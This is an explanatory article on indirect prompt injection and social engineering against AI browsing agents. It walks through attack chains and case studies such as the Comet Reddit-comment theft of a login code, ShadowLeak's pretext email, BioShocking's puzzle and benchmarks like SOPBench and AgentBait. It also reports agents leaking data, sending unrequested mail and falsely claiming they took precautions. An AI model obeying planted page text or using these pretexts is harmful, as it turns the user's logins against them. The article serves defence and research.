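# Indirect prompt injection and social engineering against web browsing agents

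## What is a browsing agent, and why can a web page give it instructions?

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser to carry out a user's task. To book a hotel in Paris, for example, the agent searches, compares prices and fills in the form on a booking site. Most of what it reads comes from people the user has never met, such as hotel owners, reviewers, advertisers and anyone with a forum account. Indirect prompt injection means placing text in that material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Researchers named the attack in early 2023, and companies that sell browsing agents still warn their customers about it. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that fraudsters use on people,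 such as a false claim of authority or a plausible pretext.

### The loop, and what the agent reads

A browsing agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model cannot operate a browser directly, so the software around it does, in a cycle that *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The software collects the content of the current page and sends it to the model along with the user's original task. The model replies with an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The software clicks the button, then collects the new page and sends that to the model. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

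Browser automation is much older than browsing agents, but it used to run from a script that a programmer had written in advance. An odd sentence on a page might break the script but could not rewrite it. An agent has no script and works out each step from the task and the current page, so it can handle sites that nobody prepared it for. As a result, other people's text is part of the input to every decision the agent makes, and a long task may involve dozens of decisions.

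Products differ in what their software sends as "the page". A browser receives a page as HTML, the markup language of the web, and turns it into the Document Object Model (DOM), a structured model of headings, links and buttons. Some agents read the DOM or a simplified text version with most of the markup removed. Agents can also read the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers build for screen readers and that gives each control a role and a name. Others work from screenshots. The Chrome extension from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, takes screenshots of the active tab. Many agents combine several of these.

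The choice matters because the user and the agent may not see the same page. White text on a white background is invisible to a person but readable in the HTML. An agent that works from screenshots will pick up words inside a picture, which an agent that reads only the DOM will miss. Shapira and colleagues point out that combining the methods makes an agent more capable but also gives an attacker more ways to reach it. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a newer way for a page's author to put content in front of the model. A supported web page can now offer the agent its own tools, which ChatGPT discovers automatically.

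### What the agent can do, and with whose logins

When a person logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to every later request. The site accepts requests with a valid token and ordinarily cannot tell whether a person or a program made them, so an agent in a logged-in browser acts as the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says a hijacked agent could in principle forward a sensitive email, send money, or edit or delete files in the cloud. The same post says the agent might encounter hostile text in emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, social media posts and web pages in general.

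How much of this applies depends on which logins the agent holds, which varies by product. The three main kinds of product are AI browsers with a built-in agent, extensions that add an agent to an ordinary browser, and agents that run on the provider's computers. The market changed considerably during 2026.

In August 2026, OpenAI shut down ChatGPT Atlas, its AI browser and the subject of much of its security writing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. Its functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, as OpenAI had announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The desktop app contains a browser that keeps its own cookies and does not use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Anthropic's desktop app also contains a browser.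 It starts without the user's logins, but Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a button that imports them from another browser. Every site on the import list is selected by default, with banking and email sites labelled and placed at the top. A user who accepts the defaults therefore gives the agent access to any banking sites on the list, although Anthropic strongly advises on the same page against using the browser to manage financial accounts.

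Extensions don't need the import, because they work in the browser the user already has. Claude in Chrome operates on the user's current page with the accounts already signed in. OpenAI's extension does much the same, and *Using your computer and browser* gives reading a company's internal dashboard as an example. Google's Gemini Spark, an agent for everyday errands, takes a similar approach. In *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in July that Spark could, with permission, browse using the owner's logged-in accounts. PPC Land's *Gemini Spark blocks EU and UK users as Google adds 160 countries* reported that the feature was not available in the European Union or the United Kingdom at launch.

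Agents hosted by the provider used to be the cautious option. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* still described a remote browser that worked only on public pages and stopped at any login screen. OpenAI lifted that limit on 25 August. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, the user types the password into a separate form, the model never sees it, and the session stays open for later tasks. Keeping the password from the model is sensible but does little against injection, because a hijacked agent can use the open session without it. Spark moved in the same direction. It had only a remote browser until July, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse*.

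In 2025 Shapira and colleagues could sort agents fairly neatly by what they could access. Extensions had access to everything in the user's browser. Agents that opened a fresh browser on the user's machine started with no logins but could access local files, and remote agents had neither logins nor local files. OpenAI's Operator was already an exception, since it ran remotely but could preserve a login between sessions. By late 2026 remote agents that can preserve logins have become common, and where an agent runs is no longer a good guide to how much damage it could do.

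### Why the model has no firm boundary

The model cannot simply treat the user's words as instructions and everything else as material to read, because it receives both in the same form. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's task and the content of the page into one long input, which the model then continues. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, described the flaw as the result of joining trusted instructions to untrusted text.

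Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Developers can mark the different parts of the input and train the model to give some parts more weight than others, but training only makes the model more likely to do this, and nothing in the software enforces it. When GPT-4 came out with a separate slot for the developer's instructions, Willison tried it with a simple translation task and still found input that made the model abandon the task.

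Training has since improved. OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy research aims to teach models which instructions to trust. But OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) called resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem", and as of late 2026, Anthropic tells users of its built-in browser that its safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

Some products made the problem worse than it had to be. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser maker Brave, reported that Comet, Perplexity's competing AI browser, passed part of a page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Developers can fix this, and the paper recommends that they do. It adds that once a model has read both the request and the page, its output is potentially unsafe however carefully the browser labelled the input.

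Better labels would not solve the whole problem, because an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds on pages. For example, a booking site may have instructions to choose dates before choosing a room, and an agent that ignored all instructions on the page could not make the booking. So the model has to judge whether each instruction serves what the user wanted, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgement.

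### Where the idea came from

Prompt injection began as an attack by users on applications. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a translation tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon its task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. Willison (2022) collected the examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In this kind of attack, called direct injection, the user is the attacker and the target is the application's instructions. Willison later argued that the harm is usually slight if the application shows its output only to that same user. Jailbreaking is also done by the user, but it targets the model's training to withhold certain content, as when a user persuades a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

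In indirect injection, the user is the victim. The attacker has no access to the conversation and only needs to leave text where the model is likely to pick it up. Kai Greshake and colleagues named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Their starting point was that earlier work had assumed the user wrote the prompt. They tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built around GPT-4. In the Bing demonstration, which Willison recounts, they hid text in a web page that a user had open beside the chat. Bing Chat then tried to get the user's real name and put it in a link that would send it to the attacker. The paper also classifies the possible harms, from data theft to injections that spread between systems like a computer worm.

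Others tried milder versions as jokes at about the same time. Mark Riedl, an academic, added a line in white text to his own profile page asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Willison reports that Bing began describing him that way. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's Princeton page has a similar request for chatbots to include the word "cow" in their output. OpenAI says that models have since become less vulnerable to direct requests like these, and that attackers have responded by turning to persuasion.

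The meaning of "prompt injection" has also changed. OpenAI now defines it as an attack by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which would exclude Goodside's original examples. Companies that write about prompt injection in browsing agents today nearly always mean the indirect kind.

### The browser's old protections and the confused deputy

Web browsers have dealt with hostile pages for decades, and their main defence is the same-origin policy. The policy stops a script from one origin (roughly, a site's address and the protocol used to reach it) from reading data that belongs to another. For example, a page in one tab cannot read the bank statement open in the next. A site's owner can make exceptions for trusted partners through cross-origin resource sharing.

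These rules restrain scripts, not the user, who can read a number in one tab and type it into another. An agent works from the user's position. Chaikin and Sahib showed that a comment on one site could lead Comet to fetch a code from the user's mailbox and post it publicly. No script crosses a boundary in such an attack, so the browser sees nothing to block. They call the old protections "effectively useless" here, which is fair as far as the agent is concerned but a little strong overall, since the policy still restrains every ordinary script on the page. Researchers have since begun to test directly whether agents break the separation between sites.

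Computer security calls a program in this position a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program tricked into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy used the term in 1988 for a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

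A browsing agent fits the description closely. It holds the user's logins, and someone who writes a web page can use them, without having any of their own, by supplying words that the agent acts on. Hardy's remedy was to have the customer hand over the right to write to a file together with its name, so that the compiler would never accidentally use its own authority on a customer's behalf. That is harder to arrange for an agent, because the model takes in the user's task and the page together and returns a single action. An instruction to click "Send" doesn't show whether the user or the page's writer wanted it.

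OpenAI's engineers use a different pair of terms that help identify where an attack could happen. A source is a channel through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. If a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's unread email, a message from a stranger is a source and the ability to send email is a sink. The attacker needs both, because the agent can't forward the user's tax documents if it can't send anything out, and the stranger can't influence it if it reads only the user's own notes. In a browser both are nearly always present, because almost any page can contain a stranger's text and OpenAI counts even following a link as a possible sink.

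## How does a web page lead an agent to open an attacker's address or act in the user's accounts?

An attacker who controls a source still has some way to go before anything dangerous happens. The planted text has to reach the agent, the agent has to go along with it, and the result has to do the attacker some good. Chaikin and Sahib divided their attack on Comet into four steps: setup, trigger, injection and exploit. The last step covers both what the agent does and what the attacker gets from it. Those can fail separately, so it is more useful to count five stages:

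1. The attacker plants content where an agent may find it.
2. The agent reads the content during an ordinary task.
3. The agent takes the content as part of the task.
4. The agent acts on it.
5. The effect reaches the attacker.

This sequence is called an attack chain, and it fails if any stage fails. The chance of harm is therefore the chance that the first stage succeeds, multiplied by the chance that each later stage succeeds given that the earlier ones have. In a hypothetical chain of five stages, each with a 90% chance of success, a single attempt would succeed about 59% of the time. Planting text takes little effort, so an attacker can leave the same comment under a thousand posts and wait for one agent to complete the chain.

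### What has to hold at each stage

Planting the text is usually the easy part of an attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, distinguish an attacker who owns a page from one who can only post on it. The owner controls everything on the page, including text that visitors never see. A commenter can write only in the comment box and has to get past the site's moderators. An attacker needs only the user's email address to plant text in their mailbox. The attack fails at this stage if a moderator deletes the comment, a spam filter catches the message, or no agent ever visits the page.

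For the second stage, the agent has to visit the page in the course of its task, and its software has to pass it the part that holds the planted text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, found large differences in what browsers pass on. All seven browsers tested passed on text further down the page than the user had scrolled. Only ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome picked up elements hidden in the page's code. Firefox's AI Mode was the most restrictive. It sent page text to its agent only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page, and the user could read exactly what it sent.

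The third stage depends on the model's judgement about which instructions serve the user, so ordinary software has little to check. CyberScoop quotes a researcher at the security company Zenity, who said that in a later attack against Comet the browser worked as designed, but the agent mistook the attacker's goal for the user's. The chain breaks if the agent ignores the planted text or reports it to the user. Attackers therefore put much of their effort into this stage. For example, Radware's *ShadowLeak* took private data through ChatGPT's research agent, and in BioShocking, the company LayerX tricked several AI browsers into leaking credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

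To act, the agent needs a suitable tool and often a login. Three of the seven browsers in the Washington test would not type into a page even when the user asked them to. An attacker who fools one of those agents can't make it fill in a form, but can make it give the user a false summary, which may still do harm. A confirmation request can also stop the attack at this point if the user reads it and refuses.

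The requirements of the fifth stage depend on the attacker's goal. To steal data, the attacker needs a way to get it out, such as a public comment, an email, a form or a request to a website the attacker runs. To steal money, the attacker needs an account to receive it. An attacker who only wants to hurt the user needs nothing back, because the harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. Blocking the ways out therefore defends well against theft but does not prevent sabotage.

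### Why opening an address can give data away

Opening a web page feels like receiving something, but the browser has to send something first. It sends the site the address that it wants, and the site commonly records that address in its logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the risk with a made-up address:

`attacker.example/collect?data=<something private>`

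The start of a URL identifies the site, and the rest is sent to that site as part of the request. The text after the question mark is usually harmless, such as a search term. If a planted instruction persuades the agent to put the user's email address there and open a URL on the attacker's site, the attacker's server records the email address in its log, even if the page it sends back is blank. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the attacker is the party at the other end.

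The user may not see the request. OpenAI points out that it can happen in the background, when the software loads an image or previews a link, so the agent can leak data without mentioning anything sensitive in its reply. In the 2023 Bing Chat demonstration, the attacker needed the user to click a link, but an agent that opens links by itself removes that step.

The security blog Embrace The Red told OpenAI and Microsoft about URL-based data exfiltration in early 2023, according to its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. That May, Microsoft changed Bing Chat so that it generally did not load images. OpenAI added a first protection in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025. OpenAI now also checks whether an address was already public before an agent opens it automatically.

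Leaking data by opening an attacker's URL requires no login on the attacker's site and changes nothing in the user's accounts, unlike sending mail, changing a setting or paying. It looks like ordinary browsing. A product could ask the user to approve every page, but the agent would then be close to useless. The agent can leak only what it already knows or can look up, but this can include a document's title, the user's address or the contents of an email.

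Actions in the user's accounts usually leave traces, such as a message in the sent folder, and they give the product an obvious moment to ask for approval. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before certain consequential actions, including purchases and emails. But the user may not be able to undo an action after the agent takes it. Many attacks need the agent both to act in an account and to open an attacker's address, because it has to go into the account to find something worth leaking.

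### The Reddit comment that took a login code

The Comet disclosure, which Brave published in August 2025, is an example of such a combination. The researchers put instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag that hides the text until a reader clicks it. The user did nothing except open the post and press Comet's button for summarising the page.

The agent went to the user's account page at Perplexity and found the user's email address. It used the address to request a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, read the code, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the original comment. The attacker could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

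The attacker did not need a server to collect the data, because the agent posted it in the same Reddit thread that contained the instructions. A filter for suspicious websites would probably have missed the attack, since the agent was using Perplexity, Google and Reddit. The one-time code did not stop the attack either. Such codes are secure only if nobody but the account's owner can read the mailbox, and the agent could read it too. The weakest part of the design was the fourth stage, where the agent had access to the user's email while handling a request for a summary. Chaikin and Sahib asked whether a browser needs that access just to summarise a Reddit discussion, and it is hard to argue that it does.

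Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and put in a first fix, which Brave found to be incomplete the day after. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, and Brave published a post about it a week later. Brave then added a note to the post that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Perplexity's head of communications said that the vulnerability was fixed, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Two months after the August fix, Brave got instructions into Comet through screenshots. Willison describes this attack, which used an image containing text that the model could read but people could not make out.

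Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit Comet before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test in which the agent collected the contents of a Gmail account and submitted them to an address that stood in for an attacker's. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close these gaps before release. Zenity later reported further flaws, including one that let an attacker take over a password manager the user had left signed in. CyberScoop dates the fix to February 2026. Comet's record suggests that closing one route of attack is weak evidence that others are closed.

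### The resignation letter

OpenAI published its own example in December 2025. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for successful injections put an email in a test user's inbox. The email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as authoritative, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

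The injection that sent a resignation letter to the user's boss was sabotage, so no data had to get back to the attacker. Blocking messages to unknown recipients would have stopped an injection that forwarded the user's tax documents, but not this one, because employees normally write to their bosses.

The user's request, to draft an out-of-office reply, was also about as narrow as email tasks get, yet the agent still read the wrong message. OpenAI sensibly advises people to avoid broad requests, such as telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed, because the extra freedom makes hidden instructions more likely to work. But it also says that narrow requests don't eliminate the risk. Its agents are supposed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but its written description of the demonstration doesn't mention the agent asking.

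OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found. It gave the new version to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around the model. The example shows that every step of an attack could succeed in a real product, but not how often this would happen, because OpenAI picked it from the attacker's successes and the attacker could see the agent's private reasoning, which an outsider cannot.

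### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington focused more on what an injection could achieve if it worked than on writing a clever one. In late January and early February 2026, they tested seven agentic browsers by hand to see whether the agents respected the same-origin policy. They used websites they had built on two separate domains.

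Many of their tests used frames. A frame displays a page from somewhere else inside another page, and websites often use frames for advertising. The policy keeps the two pages apart, but they appear together on the screen, so an agent that reads the whole screen can read both.

They also ran a deliberately simple test in which the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. The table shows the results most relevant to the chain.

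| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Followed the page in the simple test | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
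| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

For the bottom three browsers, the attack fails at the second stage if the planted text is in a frame, and at the fourth if the attacker needs the agent to type something. This protection probably comes at least partly from how the browsers are built. Chrome, Claude and Comet had both the access and the tools, and the model's refusal was the only barrier in the simple test. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

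In Atlas, the researchers carried out the whole theft by getting the agent to read content from one site and enter it into a form belonging to another. This worked both when the attacker controlled the outer page and took data from a frame inside it, and when the attacker controlled the frame and took data from the page around it. An attacker's frame is more worrying in practice, because sites with private data generally refuse to appear inside other sites' pages but may well carry advertising in frames.

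Some other findings did not involve frames. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the user had typed, even though the screen showed only dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside a page, which would give a successful attacker a lot of power. Copilot couldn't see frames, but it was the only agent that read several tabs from different sites without asking permission. Some agents mixed up what they remembered from different sites, so a fake banking page might supply a false phone number that the agent later gives out as the bank's real number, without any injected instruction.

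The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection is partly fair for the simple test, where the user had told the agent to obey the page, which an attacker would otherwise have to make it do at the third stage. But it is a weak reason not to address the fourth and fifth stages, because other people have often found ways through the third. Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, according to the University of Washington's announcement in the spring.

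Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now, and they advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded their work, and Microsoft's browser was in the safer group, but so were two competitors' browsers. A few months earlier, Trail of Bits had independently demonstrated data theft in agentic browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) and urged developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The firm did not name the products, because the affected vendors had declined to coordinate the disclosure.

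### A second study, with numbers

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues at Duke, Stanford and Berkeley published a separate paper with almost the same title as the Washington paper. They cite Roesner and Kohlbrenner as earlier research that raised the problem without measuring how often it occurs, and they built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure it.

Each main test has two parts. The user first asks the agent to do something on a page with private information, such as a bank account or a pharmacy record. The user then asks for an ordinary task on a second page, such as replying to a comment, where an attacker has planted text. The first page is no longer on the screen, but its contents are still in the agent's record of the session. The attack succeeds if the agent writes the exact piece of private data that the attacker wanted into the second page. (Wang and colleagues call the two pages "source"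 and "sink", which is confusing here, since their source is where the private data comes from and not where the attacker gets in.)

The team paired each of ten kinds of private page with each of five kinds of second page, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, making 50 pairings. Nearly all the pages were synthetic. The team ran three open-source browsers 100 times per pairing. It had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so it ran those only three times per pairing, or 150 times in total for each model.

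Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked it in 92 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The kind of page mattered a lot. Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs on the imitation Google Forms but in only 12 of 30 on GitHub, probably because forms exist to ask people for information, so a request for the user's details looks less out of place there. Each pairing had so few runs that differences between individual pairings don't mean much.

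The researchers wrote the text for these attacks by hand. For the open-source browsers, they also tried an automated method that revised the text after each attempt, which generally worked better. In one test that paired an airline account with a Reddit page, it raised the attack's success rate against the browser SeeAct from 42% to 84% of runs.

The 66% rate for Atlas covers only the later stages of the chain. Every run began with the first two stages complete, because the user had handled private data and then gone straight to the attacker's page in the same session. The rate therefore does not mean that two-thirds of Atlas users would have lost their data. Comet refused the simple instruction in the Washington tests but leaked data in well over half of these runs, where the planted text looked like a natural part of the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had warned that a refusal of their naive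 attempt did not mean a better one would fail.

Wang and colleagues also found leaks with no attacker involved. They put a private page in a frame on another site's page and had the user ask BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers, to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box on the page. BrowserOS copied private data into the other site's page every time, with all three models tested. The user had asked for everything on the page, which makes this result less alarming. The team saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no planted text.

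Their proposed remedy, SOPGuard, labels each piece of data with the site it came from. To keep the labels attached when the agent summarises or combines data, the system prompts the model to identify which earlier pieces it used. If the agent is about to write data from one site into another, the browser stops and asks the user for approval. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard cut the rate of unauthorised transfers to zero on the benchmark and made tasks 2% to 6% slower. Attacks aimed at confusing the labels raised the rate only slightly, although the team accepts that stronger ones may be possible. The user can still approve an unauthorised transfer, so the protection depends on how people respond to the warning.

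## How does social engineering work on the agent?

In the third stage of the attack chain, the agent mistakes planted text for part of its task. An attacker can try to cause this with an open command, which tells the agent to drop its task and do something else, or by misleading the agent about what its task requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to sign them up for an evening class. A comment on the page that orders the agent to post the user's identity number is an open command. The attacker could also get the number by adding a box for it at the end of the form, with a note that the college needs it to confirm the place. The agent would then only have to carry on filling in the form.

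Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) illustrates the open command with a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger, then tells the worker to disregard earlier instructions and hand over the money in the till. No worker would do it, but language models have complied with requests about as crude. Misleading people about their task, however, often works. An accounts clerk who would never give cash to a stranger may well pay a forged invoice, because paying invoices is the clerk's job.

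### From open commands to pretexts

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that attackers have been moving from giving agents direct commands to deceiving them. Early injections could be as simple as an instruction to AI agents added to a Wikipedia article, and models trained without examples of such text often followed it. OpenAI bases this claim about the shift on the attacks it has seen and gives no counts.

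Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted persuasive text on copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Each text combined a principle of human persuasion, such as authority or reciprocity, with one of five techniques known to work on language models, and each technique was used equally often. Openly telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions worked least often, succeeding in about 15% of attempts and accounting for 110 of the 948 successes. The best technique, adding a fixed string of text that disrupts the model, succeeded in about 31% of attempts, but it is hardly social engineering. The results therefore show that open commands are weak, but provide less evidence about what replaces them.

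A smaller experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to pretexts. The researchers changed up to a fifth of the planted text so that it referred to the user's actual task, for example by mentioning details of a meeting the user had asked about. This raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. The researchers chose the two most vulnerable tasks, and they warn against generalising from so few.

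Open commands can still help an attacker, depending on the model. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a fraudster who exchanges messages with an agent in charge of a simulated user's money and accounts. They ran each con on its own and then again with open commands mixed in. The commands helped the fraudster against eight of eleven models. On the Chinese-language tasks, the fraudster's success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, apparently because Claude recognised the commands as an attack and became more cautious. An attacker who doesn't know which model is reading therefore can't be sure whether adding a command will help or hurt.

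*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that social engineering is far more common in attacks against a live defence than in curated datasets of attacks. These attackers also used more obscured text and more formatting that imitates the structure of the model's input, so social engineering is one of several techniques they turn to when simple commands fail.

### Why a filter has trouble with a pretext

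A common proposal is to place an "AI firewall", a program that classifies incoming text as an attack or ordinary content, between the agent and the outside world. OpenAI says that such systems usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them is similar to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

An email might ask an employee's AI assistant to submit staff details to an outside service for validation. The same wording could be a routine request at one company and theft at another, depending on whether the company really uses that service and whether anyone asked for the details to go there. The filter has access only to the email, so it can't check either. An open command telling an AI agent to abandon its instructions is easier to catch because an honest page rarely has any reason to include one.

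A result from He and colleagues seems to support this. The fraud succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where the agent could no longer check the fraudster's story with anyone, such as by calling a relative. But the fraudster also knew much more about the victim at that level, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The extra knowledge may well explain much of the rise, because the agents seldom checked anything even when they could. Every model verified less than a third of the claims that needed checking, and several falsely reported taking precautions such as calling the police.

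OpenAI concludes that developers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a company caps the refunds a customer-service worker can give. Most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT try to get private information to a third party, and they usually fail because the model refuses.

### ShadowLeak and the routine office request

OpenAI's example of a modern attack is ShadowLeak, which Radware named. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. The user had connected the agent to Gmail, and the attacker sent the user an email disguised as an ordinary follow-up about a staff reorganisation. When the user asked for research on the day's emails about new employees, the agent read that message along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It then sent an employee's name and address to the attacker's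 server. The agent did this on OpenAI's computers, so nothing appeared on the user's screen and the employer's network monitoring had nothing to detect.

The email combined several pretexts, each addressing a reason the agent might hesitate. It claimed that the agent already had permission, presented the attacker's server as an official compliance service, and falsely assured the agent that the data was public and the transfer secure. It also set a deadline and warned that the user's report would be deficient without the transfer, which made leaking the data look like part of doing the job well.

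In ShadowLeak, Radware's researchers first asked the agent openly to send the data to an outside address, and it refused. It refused again when they claimed that the user had asked for the transfer. They got past these refusals by combining social engineering with more conventional hacking. They write that convincing the model the task was legitimate was relatively easy, and that getting the request through other restrictions was harder. For that they relied on what they had learned about the agent's tools and on reasoning that the product displayed.

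Radware reports that the final version of its email worked every time in repeated tests, while OpenAI reports a 50% success rate in tests with one user request. Neither company says how many tests it ran or explains why their results differ. Radware had several versions of the email, and OpenAI may have tested a weaker one. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

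### BioShocking and the game

BioShocking, which LayerX published in June 2026, made a harmful step look like a move in a game with no real-world consequences, whereas ShadowLeak's pretext was ordinary office work.

LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers to simple sums. The user asked the agent to solve it. After the agent had worked out that the puzzle rewarded wrong answers, the last step led it to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent copied a harmless file that stood in for login credentials and gave it to the attacker. The attack worked on all six products LayerX tried: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

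LayerX reported the problem to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. By its account, OpenAI fixed it, Perplexity closed the report without acting and Anthropic's patch failed. The three smaller companies did not reply.

The attack succeeded on all six products, but LayerX doesn't report how many times it ran the attack. It also doesn't describe a test in which the same page asked for the credentials without the game, so the demonstration can't show that the game made the agents comply. The attacker's job was also easier because the user had asked the agent to complete the puzzle, so following the page was the task, as in the simplest of the University of Washington tests. Still, a person who had agreed to play an online game would probably notice when it asked for a work password.

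### AgentBait: 500 deceptive tasks

In a more systematic test, Wu, Hong and colleagues (*When Bots Take the Bait*, 2026) built a large set of deceptive pages and ran five open-source agent frameworks on them: Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, SeeAct and LiteWebAgent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They call the attack AgentBait.

Each task has four ingredients. The user's prompt supplies a background, meaning facts the agent can rely on, and a goal. The page supplies an inducement and an objective, which is the unsafe action that the attacker wants. There are five kinds of inducement:

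- a trusted entity, such as a forged message from a bank or a colleague
- urgency
- social proof, such as a claim that most users have already agreed
- a reward
- context integration, which adds a false step to the workflow the agent is already following

The four objectives are to get the agent to grant a permission the task doesn't need, download an untrusted file, disclose personal data such as an address, and disclose sensitive data such as a card number.

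Two variables describe how the page relates to the prompt. The first is environment consistency, written α, which compares the inducement with the background:

- α = 0 if they conflict. The prompt gives the bank's real web address, for example, and the page uses a misspelled one.
- α = 1 if nothing in the background contradicts the inducement, although the agent can't verify it either.

The second is intention consistency, written γ, which compares the objective with the goal:

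- γ = −1 if they conflict, as when the user only wants to read reviews and the page asks for a home address.
- γ = 0 if the action seems to fit but goes beyond what the user wanted, such as giving a bank card number to register for a website.
- γ = +1 if the action is one the goal calls for.

An unsafe action counts as AgentBait if α = 0 or γ ≤ 0, which covers five of the six combinations of α and γ. The study excludes the sixth, α = 1 with γ = +1, because the agent is then doing what the user asked on a page that gives no sign of trouble. Five inducements, four objectives and five combinations make 100 cases. The researchers placed each case in five settings (shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email) to get 500 tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the unsafe action appeared in the agent's log.

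Averaged over the five frameworks, attacks succeeded in 67.5% of tasks. The table gives the average for each combination.

| | γ = −1 (conflicts with the goal) | γ = 0 (seems to fit) | γ = +1 (matches the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (page contradicts the background) | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| α = 1 (no contradiction) | 55.4% | 75.2% | excluded |

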